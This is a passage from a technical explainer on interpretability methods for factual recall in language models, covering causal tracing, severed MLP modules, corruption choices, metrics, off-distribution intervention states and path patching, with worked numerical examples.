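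The experimenter could check the severed graph in the same way, by freezing the MLP outputs at their average over many subjects. If the gap hardly changed, most of it would probably reflect withheld information. For this check, the severed effect would need its own baseline, measured with the averages frozen and no state restored.

### The original noise checks

In ordinary tracing, Meng and colleagues tried four alternatives to their standard noise of three times the embeddings' spread.

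| Corruption | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal noise at one times the spread | Very small total effects, so indirect effects were hard to make out |
| Noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings | Smaller effects, but large enough to trace |
| Uniform noise within three times the spread | Smaller effects, but large enough to trace |
| Standard noise on the subject and on the next token | Somewhat smaller effects, still concentrated at the last subject token |

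They concluded that causal tracing is robust to the choice of noise, provided the noise is strong enough. That threshold may not be far below the standard setting, since *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that the model can still give the right answer at a slightly lower noise level. The uniform noise is weaker than its range suggests, because its standard deviation is only about 1.7 times the spread of the embeddings.

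Under the standard corruption, the last subject token is also the last corrupted token, which might be why it stands out. When the corruption also covered the next token, the last subject token still stood out, and the MLP modules there still had a large effect.

Meng and colleagues reported no severed results under any of these alternatives. Weaker noise would probably shrink the gap, because the frozen outputs would be closer to their clean values. Corrupting the next token while keeping the subject's noise the same would leave the frozen outputs unchanged, because "is" comes after "le" and can't affect the modules there. A severed run with this corruption would therefore change the baseline but not the frozen outputs, which would help to separate the two roles.

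### Noise against another subject

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the main comparison between noise and a swapped subject in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal numbers of tokens, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. Each prompt was the clean one in one experiment and the corrupted one in another. On average, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a probability of 49.0% and a logit 6.85 higher than that of the paired wrong answer.

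Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP outputs at a time at the last subject token. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With a swapped subject, the peak was barely noticeable, whether they measured it in probability or in logits. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject. They left the first three layers out of this comparison because the first MLP module in GPT-2 strongly influences any task. They found the same difference in GPT-2 large.

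Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than adding noise did, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. On the task of completing a range of years, the attention heads that stood out under noise were mostly different from those under a swap.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into unnatural states, but they say they don't claim that the results obtained with noise are illusory. Later work has sometimes attributed a stronger claim to them. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), which replaces noise with pairs of images that differ in one property, says they showed that noise can produce illusory results.

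Another, less worrying explanation for the lower peak is that a swap from one landmark to another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, while noise may destroy it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* makes this point with Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Swapping them reveals the components that distinguish one leader from the other, but not those that identify the subject as a political leader or make the model likely to output a country. Restoring MLP outputs may therefore repair more lost information under noise. If so, the swap is the better test of whether the modules recall the particular fact, and part of the peak under noise reflects more general knowledge about the subject.

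Zhang and Nanda did not sever any modules, and their result doesn't show whether a swap would widen or shrink the gap. The frozen outputs would keep the general information that both subjects share, which should shrink the gap, but they would also favor a specific wrong answer, which should widen it.

Sen Sharma and colleagues used a swapped subject in their severed experiments on Mamba, so the gap they found there doesn't depend on noise. But the frozen outputs came from a run on another subject, so for the prompt about Michael Jordan they could add support for soccer, Pelé's sport, as well as lacking support for basketball. Without a matching experiment with noise, we can't say how much the choice of corruption changed the size of the gap.

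Newer studies have found that the corruption can change individual results without overturning the main ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) first used noise, which made the model produce degenerate text, such as repeated characters and HTML tags, in 6 of 10 test cases. The study repeated its core measurements with neutral words in place of noise, and all its structural claims held. It also warns that a degenerate baseline can inflate recovery percentages. Suppose the clean run scores 4, the corrupted run −4 and the restored run 0, so restoration recovers 4 of 8, or 50%. If noise lowers the corrupted score to −12 while the restored run still scores 0, the recovery rises to 12 of 16, or 75%.

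In vision-language models, *Where To Look?* (2026) compared blurring images with a diffusion-based corruption. The correlation between causal importance and spatial alignment was weak for most models with both corruptions. For LLaVA-NeXT, it changed from 0.042 to −0.022 under blur. Both values are close to zero, so the change of sign doesn't affect the general conclusion.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* describes a check that would suit experiments that sever modules. The check keeps the previously selected layer and expert in Qwen3 fixed and varies only the strength of the noise. If the experimenter selected the best layer again at each noise level, some layer would always look important. The study also relaxed its rules for including prompts by halving the drop in score that the noise had to cause. That gave 512 usable cases per model, and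 the main pattern held even though few of the validation cases were the same as before.

### Probability against logits

The same change in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. The gap in a severed experiment, when measured in probability, also depends on that starting point.

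Suppose only "Seattle" and "Paris" have any real probability, and let $D$ be the logit of "Seattle" minus that of "Paris". The probability of "Seattle" is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}$$

In this invented example, $D$ is −6 in the corrupted run, and severing the MLP modules lowers $D$ by 2 whichever state the experimenter restores.

| State restored after | $D$, intact | $D$, severed | Gap in logits | $P$, intact | $P$, severed | Gap in probability |
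|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 points |
| Layer 15 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 points |
| Layer 30 | −4 | −6 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 points |

The gap in probability is large after layer 5 and has almost closed by layer 15, much like the published pattern, but the gap in logits doesn't close at all. After layer 30, severing removes the restored state's entire effect, yet the gap in probability looks negligible.

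The ceiling on probability is probably not a problem for most of the prompts used with GPT-2 XL, since the right answer averaged only 27.0% in the clean run. Very low probabilities are a bigger concern. At the average corrupted probability of 8.47%, raising the right answer's logit by 1 adds about 12 percentage points. On a Space Needle prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise lowered the probability from 92.3% to 0.1%, where the same increase in the logit adds only about 0.2 points. Averaging effects measured in probability therefore gives some prompts much more weight than others, even if the modules do the same thing on all of them.

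The measure also affects which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token, summed the effects over all layers, and divided the sum at the last subject token by the sum at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the corruption was noise and the effect was measured in logits, the last subject token had less effect than the middle subject tokens. A similar shift appeared in GPT-J. The choice to sever modules only at the last subject token therefore has weaker support when the effect is measured in logits than when it is measured in probability.

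Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. In the name task, swapping the names left the right answer with a probability of 0.03, so restoring a component could lower it by at most 0.03. One head known to oppose the right name scored −0.022, just short of Zhang and Nanda's threshold for detection, but the logit difference revealed it. The same limit applies in the severed graph, where a conflict between the clean state and the frozen outputs could lower a corrupted probability of 0.1% by at most 0.1 percentage points.

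Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference, but it requires a specific wrong answer. Noise doesn't supply one, so they used the wrong answer from the paired prompt. The logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, even if the right answer's logit didn't rise. In the Louvre example, the gap is 4 in logit difference, and half of it comes from the frozen support for "Paris". Reporting the two logits separately would show this.

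Some evidence suggests that an MLP gap can remain when the effect is measured by logit difference instead of probability. Farahani and Johansson found a substantial gap in ATLAS using the log ratio of two answers' probabilities, which equals their logit difference. However, ATLAS was copying its answer from a passage. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues reported the severed effects only in terms of probability. Reporting both measures would need no extra runs, because the model already computes the logits.

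Dividing by the total effect introduces a different distortion. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* calculates IE/TE for each fact and then averages the ratios. If restoration recovers 0.25 after a loss of 0.50 on one prompt and 0.02 after a loss of 0.01 on another, the ratios are 50% and 200%, and their average is 125%. The total recovery across both prompts is 0.27 after a total loss of 0.51, or about 53%. Prompts that the corruption barely affects can therefore dominate the average.

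### Windows of layers

Many later studies have followed Meng and colleagues in restoring windows of neighbouring module outputs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses the same ten-layer window as Meng and colleagues, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* uses five layers by default.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether restoring the MLP outputs of neighbouring layers together has a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone, at the last subject token. With the original settings, noise as the corruption and probability as the measure of effect, the peak from restoring layers together was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

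Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers can produce a high peak. Restoring the layers together may stop corrupted information from passing between them, or the layers may jointly perform a computation that none of them can do alone. A high peak could therefore reflect real cooperation, but it shouldn't be credited to the layer at the centre of the window. Windows also blur the location. If a single module produced the whole effect, every ten-layer window containing it would show that effect, and the plot would have a plateau ten layers wide. They recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

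This criticism doesn't apply directly to the severed curves, because each point on them comes from restoring a single state. But freezing all the later MLP modules is also a joint intervention, on far more than ten layers. The case for the middle layers in GPT-2 XL depends on both the windowed peak and the layer where the severed gap closes. If the window exaggerates the peak, the case depends more on where the gap closes, and that layer could change if the effect were measured in logits.

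## Does the severed graph put the model into states it never reaches on its own?

Severing almost certainly puts the model into states it never reaches on its own. In an ordinary run, an MLP module's output is a fixed function of its input. In the severed graph, the stream at "le" carries a clean state while the MLP modules there add outputs computed from a damaged one. An unmodified model never produces this combination, except where the clean and damaged outputs are equal. Whether this distorts the gap depends on how later modules respond to it.

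### Where the mismatch builds up

Right after the restoration there is no mismatch, because the state of "le" is an exact copy from the clean run. The mismatch starts with the next MLP output. Write a tilde for values in the restored run of the intact graph, and keep the hat for the severed graph and the asterisk for the corrupted run. At layer $k$, the two restored runs differ at token $i$ by

$$\tilde h_i^{(k)} - \hat h_i^{(k)} = \sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\left(\tilde m_i^{(j)} - m_{i*}^{(j)}\right) + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\left(\tilde a_i^{(j)} - \hat a_i^{(j)}\right)$$

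The mismatch, like the gap, is generally largest for early states, which have the most frozen outputs above them, and disappears at the top. If the mixed stream merely disrupted the later modules, the severed curve would start low and climb towards the intact one, as it would if the MLP modules recalled the fact.

The comparison with severed attention only partly rules this out. Freezing attention also mixes outputs from two runs, and it produced no comparable gap in GPT-2 XL or GPT-J. But freezing attention may change the residual stream much less than freezing the MLP modules does, and so disrupt the model less.

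The severed graph limits where the disruption can spread, because only attention can respond directly to the mixed stream. If the experimenter swaps the subject instead of adding noise, each frozen output is also one the model produces on an ordinary prompt, so only the combination is unusual.

The intact graph isn't a natural reference either, because its restored run already mixes clean and noisy states. Severing moves the model further from the states it reaches on its own, and that further departure could distort the gap.

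### What layer normalisation does to a mixed state

Every module in GPT-2 reads the stream through layer normalisation, the rescaling step $\gamma$ in the MLP equation. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and applies learned weights $g$ and offsets $b$:

$$\gamma(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \bar x}{s(x)} + b$$

In the severed graph, $x$ is a sum $c + f$, where $c$ is the restored state plus the recomputed attention outputs, and $f$ is the sum of the frozen MLP outputs. Both parts share one divisor:

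$$s(c+f)^2 = s(c)^2 + s(f)^2 + 2\,\text{cov}(c,f)$$

The mismatch affects the last term. In the intact graph, the MLP modules compute their outputs from a stream that contains the restored state, so the outputs may point partly along that state or partly against it. The frozen outputs were computed from a different stream and are probably less related to $c$.

Suppose $s(c)$ is 10 and $s(f)$ is 6 in both graphs. If the correlation between $c$ and $f$ is 0.5 in the intact graph and 0 in the severed one, severing lowers the divisor from 14.0 to 11.7, and every feature in $c$ reaches the next module about 20% stronger. If the correlation in the intact graph is −0.5, the divisor rises from 8.7 to 11.7, and those features arrive about 25% weaker. Freezing the MLP outputs therefore also changes how strongly everything else at that token reaches later modules.

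An attention head at "downtown" computes both the key and the value of "le" from this normalised state. The value changes roughly in proportion to the state, but the attention weight depends exponentially on the match between query and key. Suppose "le" and one other token both have a match score of 5, so each gets half the weight. If the smaller divisor raises the score of "le" to 6, its weight becomes 73%. The head would then attend more to a token whose state may no longer encode the city.

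These numbers are invented, and the derivation doesn't predict the sign or size of the effect in GPT-2 XL. One could measure the effect by recording the divisor at "le" in both restored runs. The length of the mixed vector is also a poor indicator of an unusual state, because normalisation removes unusual length, but not unusual direction, before a module reads the stream.

### When an unusual state is harmless

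Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, distinguish harmless departures from "pernicious" ones. A departure $\delta$ from a state $h$ is harmless to a weight matrix $W$ if the matrix ignores it, so that $W(h+\delta) = Wh$. A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that stays inactive on natural inputs of that kind, and this misleads the researcher about how the model normally works. (Layer normalisation makes exact harmlessness rare in a transformer, because even a direction that no later head reads can change the divisor.)

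The three-layer toy model from earlier can show both cases. Restoring the state after layer 1 and severing the MLP modules leaves the subject token at (1, 0), with the subject identified but the city missing. Neither the clean nor the corrupted run contains this state after layer 2. The state is harmless here because layer 3 reads only the second number.

Now suppose that attention copies both numbers to the last token, where an extra neuron computes the first minus the second and outputs zero if the result is negative. The neuron is silent in the clean and corrupted runs and active only in the severed one. The intact score is still 1, but the gap depends on what the neuron does:

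| Neuron's contribution when active | Severed score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 1 | 0 |

The MLP module in layer 2 does the same work in every row. The hidden neuron can exaggerate its effect or hide it completely.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether this is a problem depends on the claim. A gap of 1.5 would still be correct evidence that the answer depends on the MLP output, but it would be larger than the module's normal contribution. The neuron could also have an ordinary use, for instance on names that the model recognises but can't recall facts about. In that case, (1, 0) would occur naturally on other prompts, and the neuron's response would be the model's usual response to a missing fact.

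Grant and colleagues construct a case where the same intervention works in two different ways. They take the average difference between two classes of states, A and B, and add it to states from class B. Both resulting states count as A, but one does so through a unit that class A normally uses, and the other through a unit that no natural state in either class activates. A researcher who checked only the answers would miss this difference.

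They also show that a hidden pathway can go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the altered state gives answer A as long as a separate context value is below 0.75, and answer C above that. Without the intervention, the context value would have to reach 1 to produce C. A severed model that behaves sensibly on one type of prompt could therefore behave differently on another.

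### How far common interventions depart from natural states

To see whether such departures happen in practice, Grant and colleagues tested three methods on large language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two groups of states. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state as a combination of a few learned features. They replaced states in layer 25 of the same model with these reconstructions.
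- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn which directions in a state to swap between prompts so that the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. They tested a version called Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Grant and colleagues' main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into another. They measured the distance between altered and natural states, and used the distance between two sets of natural states as a baseline. All three methods produced distances above the baseline. They note that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

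They also proved that swapping coordinates between natural states always produces another natural state only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every value of the others. This applies quite directly to severing. For example, suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 41% further from the centre than any natural state.

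In a severed graph, we can treat the restored part of the stream and the MLP outputs as the two coordinates. The MLP modules compute their outputs from the stream, so the two are strongly dependent and the mixed pair is unnatural. But later modules read only their sum, which could still resemble a natural state from some other prompt. Experiments would need to measure how often it does.

To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS training that penalises distance from a "counterfactual latent" vector, the average of natural states that have the intended properties. With a small weight on this term, the departure in the 7-billion-parameter model shrank and accuracy held up. In a synthetic task, the distance along the relevant directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new classes. The penalty reduces harmless and harmful departures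 alike, so a hidden pathway may still be active. Severing has no learned directions to adjust, so the penalty can't be directly applied to it.

### The dormant pathway and the dispute about it

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a hidden pathway of this kind in 2023. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) work through the example in detail in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. A small linear network copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights 0, 2 and 1. The first unit follows the input but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third carries the input to the output.

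Suppose the network has the input 1, and the experimenter wants to give it the hidden value for an input of 5. Swapping the third unit changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Swapping along the direction midway between the first two units instead gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but the third unit still has its old value. The difference in the first unit, which does not affect the output, has activated the second unit, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

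To detect such cases, they split a direction into the part that doesn't affect the next weight matrix's output and the part that does. They count the direction as illusory if swapping along the second part alone has a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues show that the third unit, the obviously correct answer, also fails this test, because swapping along its second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By the same arithmetic, the dormant direction gives 2.6, so it comes closer to passing than the correct one. Both figures depend on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one gives an output of 5 in both cases, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy larger. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't single out the dormant direction in this network.

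Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". Natural activity often varies in directions that the next matrix ignores, and they see the result as a fact about the geometry of the network. They find the evidence from real models weak too. Makelov and colleagues searched the MLP layers of GPT-2 for a direction that encodes the position of a name. Swapping it produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, though the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how far the swap moved the logits.

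Severing replaces whole module outputs and involves no search over directions, so it is less likely to combine an ignored direction with a dormant one. The dispute is also about interventions that succeed for the wrong reason, whereas the main severing result is that restoring an early state fails to bring back the answer. That result would be misleading if the mixed state blocked an answer that the model could otherwise have given.

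### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which interventions use a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding pathways to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit activates only above a threshold slightly higher than any value the test prompts produce, so the models answer those prompts as before. If an intervention gives the intended answer, but the answer changes when the added pathways are turned off, the intervention worked through the wrong mechanism.

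Most of the 1,405,500 interventions involved choosing between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". In three kinds of pathway, single neurons take values outside their natural range. In a fourth, called "in-range", 128 neurons all stay within their usual limits, and only the combination of their values is unusual.

Liu and Chen first tested whether the altered state's distance from natural states identifies the wrong-mechanism successes. They then limited every later MLP neuron at the last token to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. A variant of this second method first moves each layer's activity to the nearest natural pattern. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

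| Method | Pathways visible in single neurons | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour or local distance at the altered state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting later neurons to their natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving to a natural pattern, then limiting | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, the distances scored below 0.5 in every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural states than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Distance is also the easiest thing to measure in severed experiments, but a mixed state at "le" could look normal and still activate a hidden pathway, or look strange and be harmless.

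Searching for an effective intervention made the problem worse. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were visible in single neurons, 81–100% of DAS's successes went mainly through them. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural downstream activity reduced that share from nearly all successes to under 5%, but it also lowered the success rate.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. For each of three methods (swapping whole states, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS), at most 0.8% of successes in any of the four models depended strongly on neurons outside their natural range. Swapping whole states is the closest of the three to causal tracing, and its figure was 0.0% in all four models.

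The exceptions came from a restricted form of DAS, which had to avoid the directions that normally carry the answer. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the restricted method's 2,232 successes showed the warning sign when Liu and Chen excluded one main direction as well as the one DAS had found. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on "is" and "are" showed the sign (49 of 154 in one setting), as did some on the pronoun task. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token. Liu and Chen treat them as candidates, because nothing was planted in this version of the model and later layers may compensate when the test limits their neurons.

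A low rate of warnings is only weak evidence against in-range pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when they were detectable from single neurons, but at most 2.6% when the pathway was in-range. A severed graph could well produce wrong-mechanism successes through in-range pathways, since it combines values that the model computed in separate runs.

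None of these studies froze modules after restoring a state, so their results apply to the severed graph only by analogy. Severing involves no search, which counts in its favour, but unlike a single swap, it changes many layers at once.

The downstream test could be adapted by limiting the MLP neurons at later tokens to their natural ranges during the severed run, then checking whether "Seattle" becomes more likely. If it does, out-of-range activity probably caused part of the gap. The ranges should come from prompts with many different answers, because ranges taken only from prompts about Seattle could themselves bring the answer back. The test would still not detect hidden pathways in attention, which is the only part of the model that reads the mixed state directly.

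### Using a control position

Another approach is to disturb the model by a similar amount elsewhere and see whether the same effect appears. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) did this while studying how Gemma 3 27B states its confidence in an answer. The study replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other prompts, then restored one clean state at a time. The main position tested was the line break directly after the answer, and the control was the token after that.

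| Position, at layer 25 | Similarity of clean and corrupted states (cosine) | Ratio of their lengths | Confidence recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break after the answer | 0.999 | 0.94 | 24.3% |
| Next token | 0.999 | 0.98 | −1.4% |

The two restorations changed the model's state by similar amounts, but only one had an effect. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a general disturbance can't explain their results, and the comparison does make that explanation much less likely.

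The similarities don't settle whether mixed states fall within the natural range, because they compare clean and corrupted states at the restored position, not the mixture that forms in the layers above it. They are also hard to interpret. States from unrelated prompts already had a cosine of about 0.998 or more, so the information that matters may lie in a very small part of the vector. Kumaran and colleagues describe all their interventions as within the natural range, but their stronger steering interventions, which add a confidence direction to the state, had cosines of 0.992 to 0.995, below the 5th percentile of natural pairs.

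A control that restores and severs at a token such as "is" would probably show no gap simply because restoring the state there has little effect. A better control keeps the clean state at "le" but freezes the MLP outputs at "is". Those outputs might still change much less than the ones at "le", so the experimenter would have to measure both changes.

The experimenter can avoid that problem by staying at "le" and changing the frozen outputs. One version adds a disturbance from an unrelated prompt to the intact MLP outputs, matching the size of the disturbance that severing causes in each layer. If this lowers the probability of "Seattle" as much as severing does, the gap may reflect disruption in general.

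Another version freezes the outputs at their values for a different subject with the same answer, such as "Pike Place Market", which is also in Seattle. These outputs don't match the restored state either, but they can still make the right city more likely. If "Seattle" stays likely, a mismatch alone doesn't block the answer. This version would need its own baseline, with the same outputs frozen and no state restored.

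## Do other tests of the same modules agree?

For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, results from other tests mostly support the view that MLP modules at the last subject token help the model recall a fact. They also suggest that attention contributes more to recall than the severing results indicate, especially in some newer models. The evidence that the model stores the fact in these modules is much weaker.

### Path patching

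Severing blocks every path through any MLP module at one token. Path patching can single out a much smaller set of paths. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to study how GPT-2 small does the name task. To measure how one attention head, A, affects a later component, B, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a prompt with three unrelated names, and store the outputs of all the heads.
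2. Run the original prompt again with A's output from the other prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, let the MLP modules recompute, and record the input that reaches B.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give B the recorded input, and let everything after B compute as usual.
4. Compare the score of the right name with its score in the unaltered run.

Because the other heads can't respond in step 2, A affects B only through the residual connection and the MLP modules between them. B can also be the model's final output. Using the final output as B, Wang and colleagues found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly raise the right name's score and two in layers 10 and 11 that directly lower it.

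Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two modules, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual connection around each. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$, so the input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path to the output. They give each occurrence its own label:

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3)+x_2)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

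The experimenter can now change the input on one path without changing the others. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ squares its input, and $x$ is 1, which gives an output of 12. Setting only $x_3$ to 0 lowers the output by 8, and setting only $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by 5. Setting both to 0 lowers it by 9, not 13, so the effects of separate paths aren't additive here either.

Severing fits this scheme if we treat the state restored at "le" as the input. Paths through any later MLP module at "le" get the corrupted state, and all other paths get the clean state. Each of those modules then receives only corrupted copies, so it produces its corrupted-run output, as if the experimenter had frozen it. Severing is therefore a coarse case of path patching, in which one rule sorts billions of paths into two groups.

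Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also measure how much a chosen set of paths leaves unexplained. For each prompt, they take the absolute difference between the patched and the original result, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel as they can in an average of signed differences. They applied this to a two-layer model without MLP modules, in which certain attention heads continue a repeated phrase. The standard explanation of these heads accounted for only 28.2% of their effect, and adding further paths raised this to 48.6%. Even in a very small model, then, a simple account of a mechanism can leave out half of what happens. The severing experiments on GPT-2 XL did not include a comparable figure.

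### A finer test of one MLP module

Suppose the experimenter has restored "le" after layer 15 and wants to know what the MLP module in layer 20 does with that state. Path patching could isolate its direct contribution as follows:

1. Store all the attention and MLP outputs at "le" from the corrupted run.
2. Restore the clean state, hold the outputs at "le" in layers 16 to 19 and the attention output in layer 20 at their stored values, and record what the layer 20 MLP module produces.
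3. Start a new corrupted run without restoring anything. Insert the recorded output in layer 20 and hold all the other module outputs at "le" at their stored values.
4. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" rises.

The rise shows the module's effect when it reads the restored state directly and later tokens read its output directly. If the experimenter lets the later MLP modules at "le" recompute in step 3, any further rise comes from their response to that output.

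This would help with the earlier example of three MLP modules in sequence, where layer 3 recalls the city and layer 4 converts it into a form that attention can copy. In the severed curve, the whole effect of 8 appeared to come from layer 4. With path patching, layer 3 has a direct effect of 0, but an effect of 8 once layer 4 can respond. This shows that layer 3 supplies something that layer 4 passes on.

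Starting from the corrupted run misses any effect that also depends on the clean state. To include it, the experimenter can start from the intact restored run and give only the layer 20 module its corrupted input. In either version, the effect of one module may be too small to measure. On the name task, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well when any one MLP module other than the first was removed, but couldn't do the task at all when all the MLP modules after the first were removed together. Patching groups of neighbouring modules would be a reasonable compromise.

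### Blocking attention and cancelling updates

Severing modules at the subject does not test the modules at the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested both positions without adding noise. They used 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completes correctly.

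To find out when information reaches the last token, they stopped that token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. They set the match scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero, and the head then spreads the lost weight over the tokens it can still read. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. This supports the second half of Meng and colleagues' account, in which attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

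For the first half, Geva and colleagues looked at what the subject's state contains. They converted the state of the last subject token into a ranking of the vocabulary, as the model does with its final state, and took the top 50 tokens. The "attributes rate" is the share of these tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%.

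They then set the module outputs at this token to zero in ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This agrees with the severed results that MLP modules at the subject are important, and the test doesn't depend on noise or a restored state. But the attributes rate counts any related word, so the test shows that MLP modules add information related to Iron Man to the state, not that they recall the particular fact in the prompt. The effect was also strongest in the early layers, whereas Meng and colleagues emphasised the middle ones.

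Attention seems to do more than copy. Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token of an attention output at the end of the prompt matched the model's answer. They call such a match an extraction event.

| Output examined at the last token of the prompt | Prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer |
|---|---|
| Attention, unrestricted | 68.2% |
| Attention, reading only itself and the last subject token | 44.4% |
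| Attention, unable to read any non-subject token, itself included | 31.5% |
| Attention, unable to read the subject | 30.2% |
| MLP | 31.3% |

When attention extracted the answer, that answer ranked on average only about 1,000th in the subject's own state, so attention had picked it out from many candidates. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues also found an attention head whose weights map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads had such mappings, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

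These results rely on reading internal states and weights as if they were final states, which Geva and colleagues describe as an approximation. The subject's state could encode "Seattle" in a form that the vocabulary ranking misses and that a head merely converts. Still, the results show that the severed graph is ambiguous. Even if a head's weights connect the Space Needle with Seattle, the head may need MLP modules at "le" to build a state it can use. Freezing those modules would then produce a gap even though attention did the final lookup.

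Another test shows that extraction does depend on this earlier processing. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention modules the subject's states from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Separately, the MLP row in the table suggests that MLP modules at the end of the prompt also extract some answers, and severing at "le" leaves those modules running.

### What to put in place of a disabled module

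Geva and colleagues replaced module outputs with zeros, whereas Meng and colleagues used outputs computed under noise. Wang and colleagues preferred average outputs because later modules may have come to depend on a module's usual output. Replacing an output with zeros removes that usual part along with everything else, and Wang and colleagues found that doing so gave noisy results.

An invented example shows the difference. A module outputs 6 on a prompt about Seattle and 4 on a prompt about Paris, and the two prompts are equally common. A later module subtracts 5, which gives the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris".

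| Value inserted on the Seattle prompt | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None (the module's own output, 6) | 1 | none |
| Average over prompts (5) | 0 | 1 |
| Output on the Paris prompt (4) | −1 | 2 |
| Zero | −5 | 6 |

Only the first drop reflects the loss of information about the city. The Paris output adds evidence for the wrong answer, and zero disrupts a later calculation unrelated to this particular city. An average isn't always neutral, though, because it depends on which prompts the experimenter averages over and can be a value that the module never produces.

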